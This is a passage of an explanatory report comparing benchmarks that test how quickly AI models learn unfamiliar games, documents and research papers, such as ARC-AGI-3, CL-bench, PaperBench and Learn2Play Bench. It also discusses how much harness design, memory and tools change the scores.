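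In the annual competition, teams build systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3 and run them on limited hardware without internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. That score isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because it comes from other games and a purpose-built system. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, is for the first eligible system to score 100%.

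*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which teams could see before the final results. The system ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents tested guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions, then saved the confirmed rules, the guesses they had ruled out and reusable scripts in files. No part of the system trained on the test games, so it stored what it learned about each game only in its context window or in those files.

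### Knowing the rules and playing well

ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented shorthand to track the state and plan moves. For the payment system, such a model might be "fail → wait ×2 → same label → stop at 4", which is short enough to retain over many steps and lets the agent predict the next event. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure probably comes from runs in OpenAI's preferred harness, because an agent that efficient would score far more than 62.7%.

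The notes suggest that Astra understood the games, but they don't show how accurate its rules were or whether the shorthand helped. Zeng and colleagues made both easier to check by having agents write the rules as a program. The program predicts the result of each action, and the harness compares its predictions with all past events. In one game, an agent without this check revised its program to fit the current level better, but the revision made other rules wrong, and the share of past events the program explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. When the researchers replaced the programs with prose in the ten hardest public games, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 72.9% to 58.8%. This supports the idea that precise, checkable rules help, although the agents using prose also could no longer run their model as a simulation.

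The same study shows that an agent can know the rules and still get a poor RHAE score. In the fifth level of ls20, the player has to transform a symbol to match a target while a marker moves around and energy runs out. One agent entered the level with a program that correctly reproduced all 252 events it had been checked against, but it had no tool for searching through possible plans and worked out its route by hand. It took 233 actions, while the full system took 65. Before the maximum applies, that difference alone would lower the level score by a factor of 13. RHAE measures exploration, understanding and planning together, so a low score doesn't show which of them went wrong.

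An agent can also complete levels by trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a 2025 preview contest whose winner scored 12.58% on hidden games. The winner used a small neural network to learn which actions were likely to change the picture, then tried many of those actions so that it might win by chance. Squaring the ratio of action counts keeps the score for this kind of search low, but the winner still completed 18 levels.

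People's moves are just as ambiguous, so Liu, Warrier and colleagues had players think aloud. If one player spends 20 extra actions testing a strange object and another spends 20 acting on a false belief about the goal, they get the same RHAE score, but the first probably knows more by the end. An agent's notes can provide similar information if they record what it actually believes. Neither speech nor notes are a perfect record, since talking or writing may change how the player plays.

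### Explore first, answer questions later

AutumnBench, which Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025), separates learning from performance. The agent first explores a small grid world for as long as it wants, without a goal or a score. It then takes a test that it couldn't prepare for specifically. There are 43 worlds and three kinds of test, which makes 129 tasks:

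- **Prediction:** the agent sees a new sequence of events with parts hidden and works out what is missing.
- **Planning:** it receives a goal and has to find actions that achieve it.
- **Change detection:** it enters a version of the world in which a rule has changed and has to recognise when the behaviour differs from what it learned.

In the payment system, these tests might be filling a gap in the record of a failed charge, getting a test charge refused as a duplicate, and noticing that a new version no longer keeps the same label across attempts. An agent that had learned only one route to one goal would probably fail the first and third tests, while one that understood the system but planned badly would do poorly only on the second. Separate scores for each test therefore give much more information about the agent's understanding than a single action count does.

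The researchers tested 517 people and three leading models from 2025, and the people did better. Their human baseline is the 80th percentile, a score that about four in five participants didn't exceed. This can be close to ARC Prize's median, though it sounds much stricter. If only four of ten players complete a level in ARC-AGI-3, the "median player" of those four is the third fastest of the ten.

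AutumnBench is a weak measure of speed because it doesn't penalize exploration. An agent that needs 10,000 actions to learn a world can score as well as one that needs 50. Researchers could combine the two approaches by stopping separate runs after 50, 100 and 200 actions and giving the agent the same kinds of test each time.

DiG-bench, a benchmark from August 2026 that Zeng and colleagues used, limits steps and also counts mistakes. In one of its games, the agent submits strings of characters and learns whether each one satisfies a hidden rule. It must then classify new strings, and it loses one of a small number of lives for each wrong answer. Counting mistakes is better than counting actions when errors have serious consequences. At the payment company, a hundred harmless test charges would matter less than one duplicate charge to a real customer. With the basic harness, GPT-6 Astra won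 11 of the 21 public games at medium effort, 16 at high effort and 19 at maximum effort. At least one person had solved every game in the benchmark on a first attempt.

### Do the scores mainly measure perception?

People see an ARC-AGI-3 game as a picture, whereas the official harness gives models a table of 4,096 numbers. A model that can't tell from the table that two shapes are mirror images may fail even if it is good at learning rules. Some critics therefore argue that the scores depend more on perception than on learning.

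An experiment by Han and colleagues supports this. When they replaced the numbers with images in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 47%. The rules and the model stayed the same, so the old score greatly understated what the model could learn.

But the problem may be the volume of text rather than poor perception. A frame takes about 4,000 tokens as numbers and about 300 as an image, and the official harness shows up to seven frames after each action. Han and colleagues also tested the numbers in their own harness, which shows only the latest frame and lets the model look up earlier ones. There the model scored about as well as with images, so it evidently could extract the shapes from the numbers in that harness.

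They also redrew the same games in three dimensions, which made them harder to see but left the rules unchanged. The score in their harness fell from 99% to 84%, and the agent took 20,640 actions, more than the 17,135 in the human baseline. Perception affects how many actions an agent needs, but it doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since the agent still did well.

ARC Prize denies that perception limits the scores. Its main evidence in *ARC-AGI-3* is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game in the official setup but 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, so the model must have been able to read the frames. This is convincing for that game, but the same model scored 0% with both setups in another game, bp35, and poor perception could still be the reason.

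The results on DiG-bench are more useful here because its games are short strings with little to perceive. Zeng and colleagues report that the best model in the benchmark's original tests won 71.4% of the games, but only 40% in the two hardest tiers. Hidden rules can therefore be hard for a model to learn even when it sees everything clearly. The ARC-AGI-3 scores from before September probably understate how well models learn, but better perception alone wouldn't have raised them to human level.

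### Would a fast learner of games also learn a codebase quickly?

A model can do well on codebase benchmarks and poorly on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol solves nearly all the issues in SWE-bench Verified but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of this gap comes from the harness, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a much higher score for the same model. The two kinds of benchmark also rank models differently. Claude Opus 5 answers questions about codebases about as well as GPT-6 Astra on SWE Atlas, but in ARC Prize's official setup for ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 41% on the public games and Astra scored 63% on the harder semi-private ones. These are single comparisons at different effort settings, so they show only that a score on one kind of benchmark is a poor guide to a score on the other.

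There are good reasons to expect a difference between games and codebases. In a game, every action reveals something and changes the situation, so a careless experiment can ruin the level, whereas opening a file changes nothing. Games also exclude most prior knowledge, which is impossible with a codebase. The games are much smaller than codebases, and their designers arranged the levels so that agents learn something in each one that they need in the next. A codebase has no introductory level, and the important rule may be in a file that looks irrelevant.

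Faisal reports that ARC Prize's team sees the abilities its games measure, including planning, memory and exploration, behind AI's recent mathematical proofs as well. This is an analogy rather than a test. Han and colleagues also got good results with their harness on other browser games and visual puzzles, which shows that the harness is useful for other visual tasks, but not that skill at games helps with software.

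The games are most relevant to the parts of software work where reading isn't enough. An agent may need to send several test replies through SimpleLogin to see who receives them, or find out how the bank responds to a repeated label without access to its code. In both cases, the agent needs to choose informative experiments and give up wrong guesses.

Epoch AI's MirrorCode is the closest software equivalent of a game with hidden rules, because the agent has to learn what a program does by running it. But the agent can run the program any number of times, so the score doesn't measure how quickly it learns. Researchers could count the runs an agent makes before its copy of the program first passes the hidden tests, and compare that with how many an engineer new to the program needs. A correlation between this count and RHAE across many models would be much better evidence of a shared ability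 than the current leaderboards.

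## How is comprehension of research papers and other new documents tested?

An agent given a document has to read the rules and use them correctly, rather than discover them by acting as it would in a game without instructions. Suppose the payment company switches to a new bank, which sends a 60-page manual. The agent might have to find one fact in the manual, such as how long the bank stores the label of a charge, or write a retry schedule that obeys every rule in it. It might also have to carry out work that a document describes, such as building a fraud detector from a research paper. Researchers test these three abilities with different benchmarks.

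The first tests checked whether a model could find a fact. In a "needle in a haystack" test, the researcher hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. The test is localised however long the text is, because only that sentence matters.

### Learning rules from a document

In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University released CL-bench, which tests whether models can learn something new from a document and then apply it. The benchmark has 500 contexts, each a document or set of documents, with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 rubric items in total. A model solves a task only if its answer meets every rubric item for that task. Experts spent an average of about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

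| Category | Tasks | What the contexts contain, for example | GPT-5.1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | 663 | The laws of an invented country | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | 566 | A new game or programming language | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | 471 | A product manual | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 199 | Data from an experiment | 18.1% |

CL-bench gives the model the whole context in a prompt that averages about 10,400 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 words. The model doesn't have to search for anything, so CL-bench measures the passive side of the active-passive gap. It doesn't measure speed.

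The experts made the material new to models by inventing it, altering something real (such as a scientific definition or a historical event), or taking it from obscure or very recent sources. With altered material, a model that answers from memory instead of from the document will get the answer wrong.

Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, which Dou and colleagues take as confirmation that the tasks depend on the contexts. All-or-nothing scoring weakens this evidence, because the average task has 16.6 criteria and a model that met half of them by guessing would still solve almost no tasks. The share of individual criteria that a model meets without the contexts would be a better check.

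One context is the documentation of a fictional drone delivery service. The model has to turn an operator's requests into commands, refuse unsafe requests and offer a permitted alternative. The operator tells the model to send drone D-998 to Sector 4 with hazardous goods in gusting wind, and to bypass the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro identified the nonexistent command and refused. But its alternative plan left out the mandatory command that requests airspace, and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria, so it failed.

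Dou and colleagues tested ten models, which scored 17.2% on average. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 23.7%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, and it often failed to follow causal chains in long contexts and broke rules explicitly stated in the context. Longer reasoning made little difference, since GPT-5.1 still scored 21.2% at low effort.

How a document presents its knowledge can matter more than its subject. Models did much better at finding and applying an explicit regulation than at giving legal advice on a complicated dispute, by more than 25 percentage points for Qwen 3 Max. They scored lowest, averaging 11.8%, when they had to infer a pattern from data or work within a simulated environment. These tasks resemble the games with hidden rules, except that the model can't run experiments.

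### Why models fail when everything is in front of them

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the models were failing to find the relevant passages. They tried twelve existing methods that retrieve or reorganise parts of the context, or check the answer. None beat giving GPT-5.1 the whole context by more than one percentage point, so better searching evidently doesn't solve tasks of this kind.

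In Zhong and colleagues' baseline run, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. Their figures imply that the average failed answer missed about five criteria, so their description of most failures as near misses is too generous. Only 281 of roughly 1,470 failed answers missed exactly one criterion, and correcting all of those would have raised the share of tasks solved to about 37%. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. About half of the model's failed answers missed three criteria or fewer, and about a quarter missed more than five.

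Zhong and colleagues then sorted the criteria by whether they concern what the answer states or whether it follows the document's own rules about format, procedure and checking. In their example, a model reads a 40,000-token document about event logs and has to record anything unusual. A model that notices a missing event number has understood the content, but the document also requires a specific warning label in such cases, so an answer without the label is wrong. They classified 55% of the criteria as being about the document's rules and 23% as being about content, while the rest were unclear.

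They conclude that discovering local rules is a key bottleneck, because when an answer missed only one criterion, that criterion was a local rule 75% of the time. But across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.1 did no worse on local rules than on criteria in general. It passed about 77% of local rules, based on an average of the pass rates they report for different types of rule, weighted by the number of criteria, and 76% of all criteria. Local rules seem to account for most failures because there are so many of them.

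The task itself gave enough information to infer only 23% of the local rules, so the model had to get the others from the context. When told to do this, it wrote lists of rules that covered 94% of the relevant criteria. The payment agent that overlooked the label while writing code may have had the same weakness.

Writing the list before answering raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 26.1%, and checking and repairing the answer against the list raised it to 28.1%. Swapping the lists between tasks lowered the score below the baseline, and general self-criticism with the same amount of computation brought no gain, so the improvement came from the specific rules. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports a similar gain for the older GPT-4.1, from 11.1% to 16.5%, when it could use notes that models had generated from the context.

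Even when given a list of nearly all the rules, GPT-5.1 failed 72% of the tasks. Discovering the rules was therefore only part of the difficulty, and much of the rest must be applying many of them at once without a mistake. As with long coding tasks, a small chance of error on each requirement can lead to a low score when there are many requirements. AI companies have released much stronger models since GPT-5.1, so current ones can probably complete well over 28% of the tasks.

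### Learning from explanations or copying examples

A model can also succeed by using a different part of the document from the one the test is meant to cover. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues had language models translate between English and Kalamang, a language with about 200 speakers. The first grammar of Kalamang appeared only in 2022. The models received this grammar, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentences with translations. Tanzer and colleagues also prepared extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens from the grammar.

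The benchmark scores translations with chrF, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short sequences of characters, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The models seemed to have learned much of the language from one book.

A grammar book contains explanations, such as where the verb goes, and example sentences with translations. The Kalamang book has more than 1,000 examples in its 500 pages. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues measured the effect of each part separately. When models already had the examples, adding the explanations raised scores by 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered them by 0.3 for translation into English, on a metric closely related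 to chrF. Removing the examples lowered scores by up to 8 points. The pattern was similar for Nepali and Guarani, which the models had seen in training.

Almost all of the book's benefit therefore came from its examples. Models may still understand grammatical explanations but not need them for translation. Aycock and colleagues found that a summary of a language's grammatical features helped with tasks about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is correct.

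Any claim that a model has understood a document needs this kind of control. Suppose the new bank's manual states that every attempt at a charge must carry the same label, and also shows three sample messages with identical labels. An agent could get the code right by copying the samples, without understanding the rule. The difference would appear only in a case the samples don't cover, such as a customer who changes cards between attempts. A tester could find out what the agent relied on by removing the rule, keeping the samples and checking whether the score changes.

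Copying examples is probably less of a problem in CL-bench. Zhong and colleagues traced the local rules to the contexts and found that 72% were stated explicitly and another 21% appeared as patterns for checking an answer. Only 2% had to be inferred from examples. CL-bench is therefore a better test of following explanations than the Kalamang benchmark, but a weaker test of working out unstated rules.

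It is also hard to guarantee that a language is new to a model. Ruder points out in *True Zero-shot MT* that most models have probably seen some text in most languages available on the web. Some of a model's knowledge of Kalamang could therefore in principle come from training instead of the book.

### Messy records and documents with pictures

The documents in CL-bench are well organised, but in practice the information an agent needs is often scattered. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same two institutions, uses everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and activity logs. In one of its 405 tasks, the model reads a long chat about a book club dinner. Members propose dates, change their minds and drop out, and the model must work out the final date and place, and who settled them. One late message can change the meaning of many earlier ones, as a single change can in a codebase.

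The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of these tasks. Models often confused the people in a chat. Their success was only weakly related to the length of the material, so scattered information can evidently be hard to put together even when there isn't much of it. On CL-bench, by contrast, scores fell as the input got longer.

*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to documents with images. Its 3,443 items are divided into three levels. At the first level, the model only has to find and combine evidence, for example on a subway map. At the second, it applies a familiar method to new information, such as calculating a company's return on equity from its financial report. At the third, it has to learn something new from the document. In preliminary results for six models, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, a small open model, came first with 28.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 18.9%.

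This ranking depends on two of the fourteen datasets, which supply almost half of the items. On the other twelve combined, GPT-5.4 scored about 24% and InternVL about 13%. InternVL scored zero on the financial reports because they didn't fit in its context window.

One of those two datasets also makes up most of the third level. The model gets a medical paper that stops before the results section and has to state what the researchers found. This tests prediction, except where earlier figures reveal the results. A model with good medical judgement could do well without learning anything new from the paper. The scoring also subtracts a point for every unsupported finding. If a paper has five findings and a model lists four of them plus three unsupported ones, it gets (4 − 3)/5, or 20%. A model that lists many possibilities will score badly even if it understood the study. These problems make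 the third-level scores weak evidence about learning from documents.

The part of that level taken from CL-bench itself is more relevant, but it has only 96 tasks, with the tables turned into images. Four of the six models solved none of the tasks. Qwen3.6-27B solved the most, with nine, although it also graded the answers.

### Carrying out what a paper describes

An agent that has understood a research paper should be able to do what the paper describes. Three benchmarks test this in different ways: CORE-Bench (Princeton University, 2024), PaperBench (OpenAI, 2025) and ResearchCodeBench (Stanford University, 2025).

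| Benchmark | What the agent or model receives | What it has to do | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | The code and data behind a published paper | Run the code and answer questions about the output | 21% on the hardest level (GPT-4o) |
| PaperBench | A machine learning paper, without its authors' code | Write and run code that reproduces the main results | 24% (o1) |
| ResearchCodeBench | A machine learning paper and its code, with a piece missing | Write the missing piece | 37% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

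CORE-Bench requires the least reading. It has 270 tasks based on 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. On the hardest level, the agent has to install the right software, work out how to run the code, and report results such as a model's accuracy or a value from a chart. The agent has to understand the instructions and the output, but it can succeed without knowing why the researchers chose their method.

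Later CORE-Bench results support this view. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's original harness and 78% in Claude Code. The benchmark's creators then corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the Claude Code score to 95%, and declared the benchmark solved. The papers and the model were the same in both harnesses, so most of the difference must have come from how well the agent could work with the software.

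PaperBench requires much more reading and engineering. Agents try to reproduce 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the reproductions into 8,316 small criteria. Each criterion concerns whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, or whether the results matched the paper. A language model grades the work, and the agent gets partial credit.

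An agent can understand a paper well and still lose many of these points because an experiment crashes or takes too long. OpenAI also released a lighter version that grades only the code, without running it. Its o1 model scored 43% on the lighter version and 24% on the full one. The code-only score comes closer to measuring reading, although an agent still needs programming skill to turn a correct understanding into correct code.

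OpenAI compared o1 with people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41% after 48 hours, while o1 reached 27%. However, o1 was ahead at first. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then hardly improved. The people began slowly, perhaps because they were still reading, and overtook it after about a day, so o1 would have appeared faster in a test that ended after ten hours.

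ResearchCodeBench best isolates reading comprehension. Its 212 tasks come from 20 recent papers. In each task, the researchers removed a few lines of code that implement one of the paper's new ideas, and the model has to write them from a formula or paragraph in the paper. The rest of the code is in place, so the model doesn't have to set up software or run long experiments. Automatic tests check whether the new code works.

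A model may also be able to guess part of the missing code from the names around it and from how the rest of the program uses it. The researchers therefore ran models with and without the paper, the same kind of control that Aycock and colleagues used for the grammar book. Stronger models did clearly better with the paper, while weaker ones gained little. The gain from the paper measures reading better than the total score does, because it excludes what a model could do from the code alone.

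## How much of a score comes from the agent's memory and tools?

The harness determines what a model can look back at and which tools it can use, so the same model can score very differently in different harnesses. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort in one harness and 99.9% at high effort in the other.

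The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets them keep only their own notes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compact the history when it gets long. By default, ARC Prize gives models no extra tools such as code execution, so the two harnesses differ mainly in memory.

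Suppose the payment agent sends a test charge with a new label to see whether the bank will refuse it. In the Standard harness, the agent will know ten steps later why it sent the charge only if it wrote the reason down, whereas the Provider Adapter would have kept the reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
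| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Better memory also made the runs cheaper, by 34% at maximum effort and 60% at medium. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort setting in both harnesses. On these, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The earlier figure, that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, also comes from the Provider Adapter runs, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

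More reasoning effort raised the Standard score by 24 points but made no clear difference with the Provider Adapter. Provider Adapter scores were already close to 100%, which left little room for improvement, and ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so differences of about a point may be noise. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". If the model did no private reasoning in that run, most of the gain must have come from something in the harness other than preserved reasoning, such as a fuller record of past moves and their results.

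### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 40 frames, and a single action can produce several. On a long level, the model could lose the record of its first experiments before finishing.

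When OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports a score only for both changes together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, which may be why they do badly without it.

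Reports of these results often compared scores from different sets of games or different harnesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. Opus 5 scored 41% on the public games in ARC Prize's harness, so OpenAI's settings brought GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Opus 5 rather than ahead of it. In September, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web, which had made this comparison itself, points out that Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

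### Adding tools to memory

The chipmaker NVIDIA got 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, using a harness called AVO. AVO lets the model write and run code, and keeps earlier results and reasoning in a persistent memory. A separate supervisor can redirect the agent if it seems stuck. NVIDIA had previously used AVO to speed up programs that run on graphics chips, in one case running it continuously for seven days. The harness is therefore not specific to games, although NVIDIA borrowed parts of the game interface from Han and colleagues' VISTA.

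AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, 12% fewer than VISTA needed with the same model. It showed the model each frame as text, so Opus 5 didn't need images to understand the games. NVIDIA contrasts its 100% with the 30% from ARC Prize's test, but warns that the two runs also differed in reasoning effort and other settings. They used different games as well, so the 41% that Opus 5 scored on the public games is a fairer starting point. (ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as the harder set, but both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them.)

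A complete record of the game and the tools to search it may be enough for a high score, even if the harness doesn't preserve the model's reasoning. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler harness for Opus 5. For each batch of moves, the harness starts an agent that can search a log of the whole game and run scripts. The agents wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. However, both results come from developers promoting their own harnesses, and the public games came out four months before Opus 5, so the model may have seen them in training.

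Neither result shows which part of the harness mattered most. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, added parts one at a time to an agent that ran in Codex:

- **Text:** the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- **Program:** it also has to maintain a program that models the game.
- **Simplification:** the harness also prompts it from time to time to replace special cases with general rules.
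- **Verification:** the agent also has to make its program reproduce every past observation exactly, and gets checking programs and templates to help.

Rodionov ran each version on the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two effort levels. The verification version always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used much more computation. With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the program version at both effort levels, so having to maintain a program didn't reliably help. Changing the model or the effort level often affected the score more than changing the version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the text version finished every level and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

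All of Rodionov's agents kept their conversation and files and could run Python. The versions differed only in their instructions and starting files, which may explain why their scores differed so little when ARC Prize found that the harness can matter by dozens of points. The studies suggest that scores depend heavily on access to earlier work and general tools, and less on detailed instructions for organising knowledge, especially for strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same 25 games ranges from 13% in ARC Prize's harness to about 99% in Rodionov's verification version.

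### Having information and using it

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), a follow-up from October, changed one instruction in a general-purpose agent to encourage it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then resumed the conversation without answering the report, reminded the agent of its goal and suggested that it reread the description of the environment if necessary. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and effort level. Scores on a set of mazes rose in seven of eight comparisons, while those on practical command-line tasks hardly changed.

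The agent still did worse than one designed for ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov then had the script, rather than the agent, restart the game after each failed attempt. This closed between 34% and 60% of the gap, even though the agent already had the rule for when to restart. Playing seven tutorial mazes before the one that counted made GPT-5.5 do worse at both effort levels, while GPT-5.6 Sol did better at one level and had mixed results at the other.

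A low score can therefore mean that an agent had the right information but didn't use it, like a payment agent that reads the rule about labels, then ignores it when writing code. However, the modified agents used more tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from additional thinking.

### Learning over repeated attempts

Memory matters even more when an agent gets several attempts at the same task. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 new text games. The agent knows its goal and the available actions but not the rules, some of which are deliberately counterintuitive. In one game about office life, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. In another, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he refuses.

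Agents get five attempts at each of 15 games and ten at each of the five hardest, which together carry half the weight in the overall score. They play every game in three separate runs and remember nothing from one run to the next. A score of 100 corresponds to the best possible result where Li and colleagues could establish it, and otherwise to the best one they had found or an estimate. They report four measures:

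- **Peak** is the best score in a run, averaged over the three runs.
- **Average** is the mean score over all attempts.
- **Gain** is the average of the last few attempts minus the average of the first few (two at each end for games with five attempts, and three for games with ten).
- **Slope** is how many points the score rises per attempt, according to a straight line fitted to all the attempts.

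If an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 60, its peak is 60, its average is 44, its gain is 35 and its slope is 11. If another agent works out the rules during its first attempt and scores 60 every time, its average is 60, but its gain and slope are both zero. Gain and slope therefore miss learning that happens during the first attempt. The average is a better measure of speed, although it also rewards lucky guesses at the start.

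The agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, unless the table names another.

| Player | Peak | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
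| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
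| Top three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 5.54 |
| Top five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

Among the models run in OpenCode, Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and average, and Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest gain and slope. Its higher gain and slope don't make Qwen the better learner. If scores rose steadily, Qwen went from about 38 to 64 and Opus 5.5 from about 50 to 72, so Opus was ahead throughout. The difference between their gains is also small compared with the variation between runs.

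The harness again had a large effect. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to OpenAI's Codex raised its peak by 17 points, enough to lift it from eighth to fourth among the eleven models in OpenCode. Opus 5 also did better in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it cost an estimated $0.65 per attempt instead of $2.57. Li and colleagues suggest this is because companies train models in their own harnesses and adapt the harnesses to the models, but they didn't test this explanation.

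### Full records or short lessons?

Li and colleagues also compared several ways of carrying experience from one attempt to the next. The simplest puts the complete record of earlier attempts in the prompt. Reflexion has the model write short lessons after each attempt, and EvoTest has it rewrite its own instructions.

With Kimi K3, full records gave the highest peak, gain and slope of the six methods, and tied with EvoTest for the highest average. Li and colleagues think this is because a summary can turn a hasty conclusion into a fixed rule, whereas a full record preserves the evidence against it. In a game about combining gems, an EvoTest agent tried one combination of higher-grade gems, which failed. Its rewritten instructions then prohibited combining gems of that grade or the next, and its scores stalled at 83 out of a possible 791.

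The advantage didn't hold with Opus 5, where EvoTest and Reflexion both had higher peaks (66.1 and 64.8) than full records (60.9). Across the three models that Li and colleagues tested this way, full records had the best average, gain and slope, but Reflexion had the best peak. Agents can jump to conclusions even without a method like EvoTest or Reflexion. An Opus 5 agent in OpenCode, which keeps earlier attempts available, decided after one failure never to combine grade-three gems, and then kept repeating the same plan.

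Full records also use many tokens, about 3.5 million per attempt with Opus 5, which is nearly seven times as many as Reflexion used. For long work in a codebase of 500 files, the full record may not fit in the context window and would then have to be shortened. Shortening needn't do much harm, since Astra scored nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that compacts long histories. Sapunov's experiments also suggest that summaries can help, since GPT-5.3-Codex did better when it could look back at its own maps.

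### Remembering the answer or the rule

An agent can improve on a repeated task by memorising what worked, without understanding why. To test for this, Learn2Play Bench changes the characters, objects or layout between attempts in half of its games but keeps the rules the same. Li and colleagues compared how fast agents improved on these games with how fast they improved when the same version repeated.

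Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed and by 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5's improvement fell only from 4.1 to 3.5 points per attempt. Judging from the logs, this seems to be because Opus 5 applied earlier lessons to the new details. In one late attempt at the office game, it used what it had learned about earlier bosses to predict what new ones would like from the objects on their desks, and scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and scored 67. In the game about the king, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu even though the menu changed.

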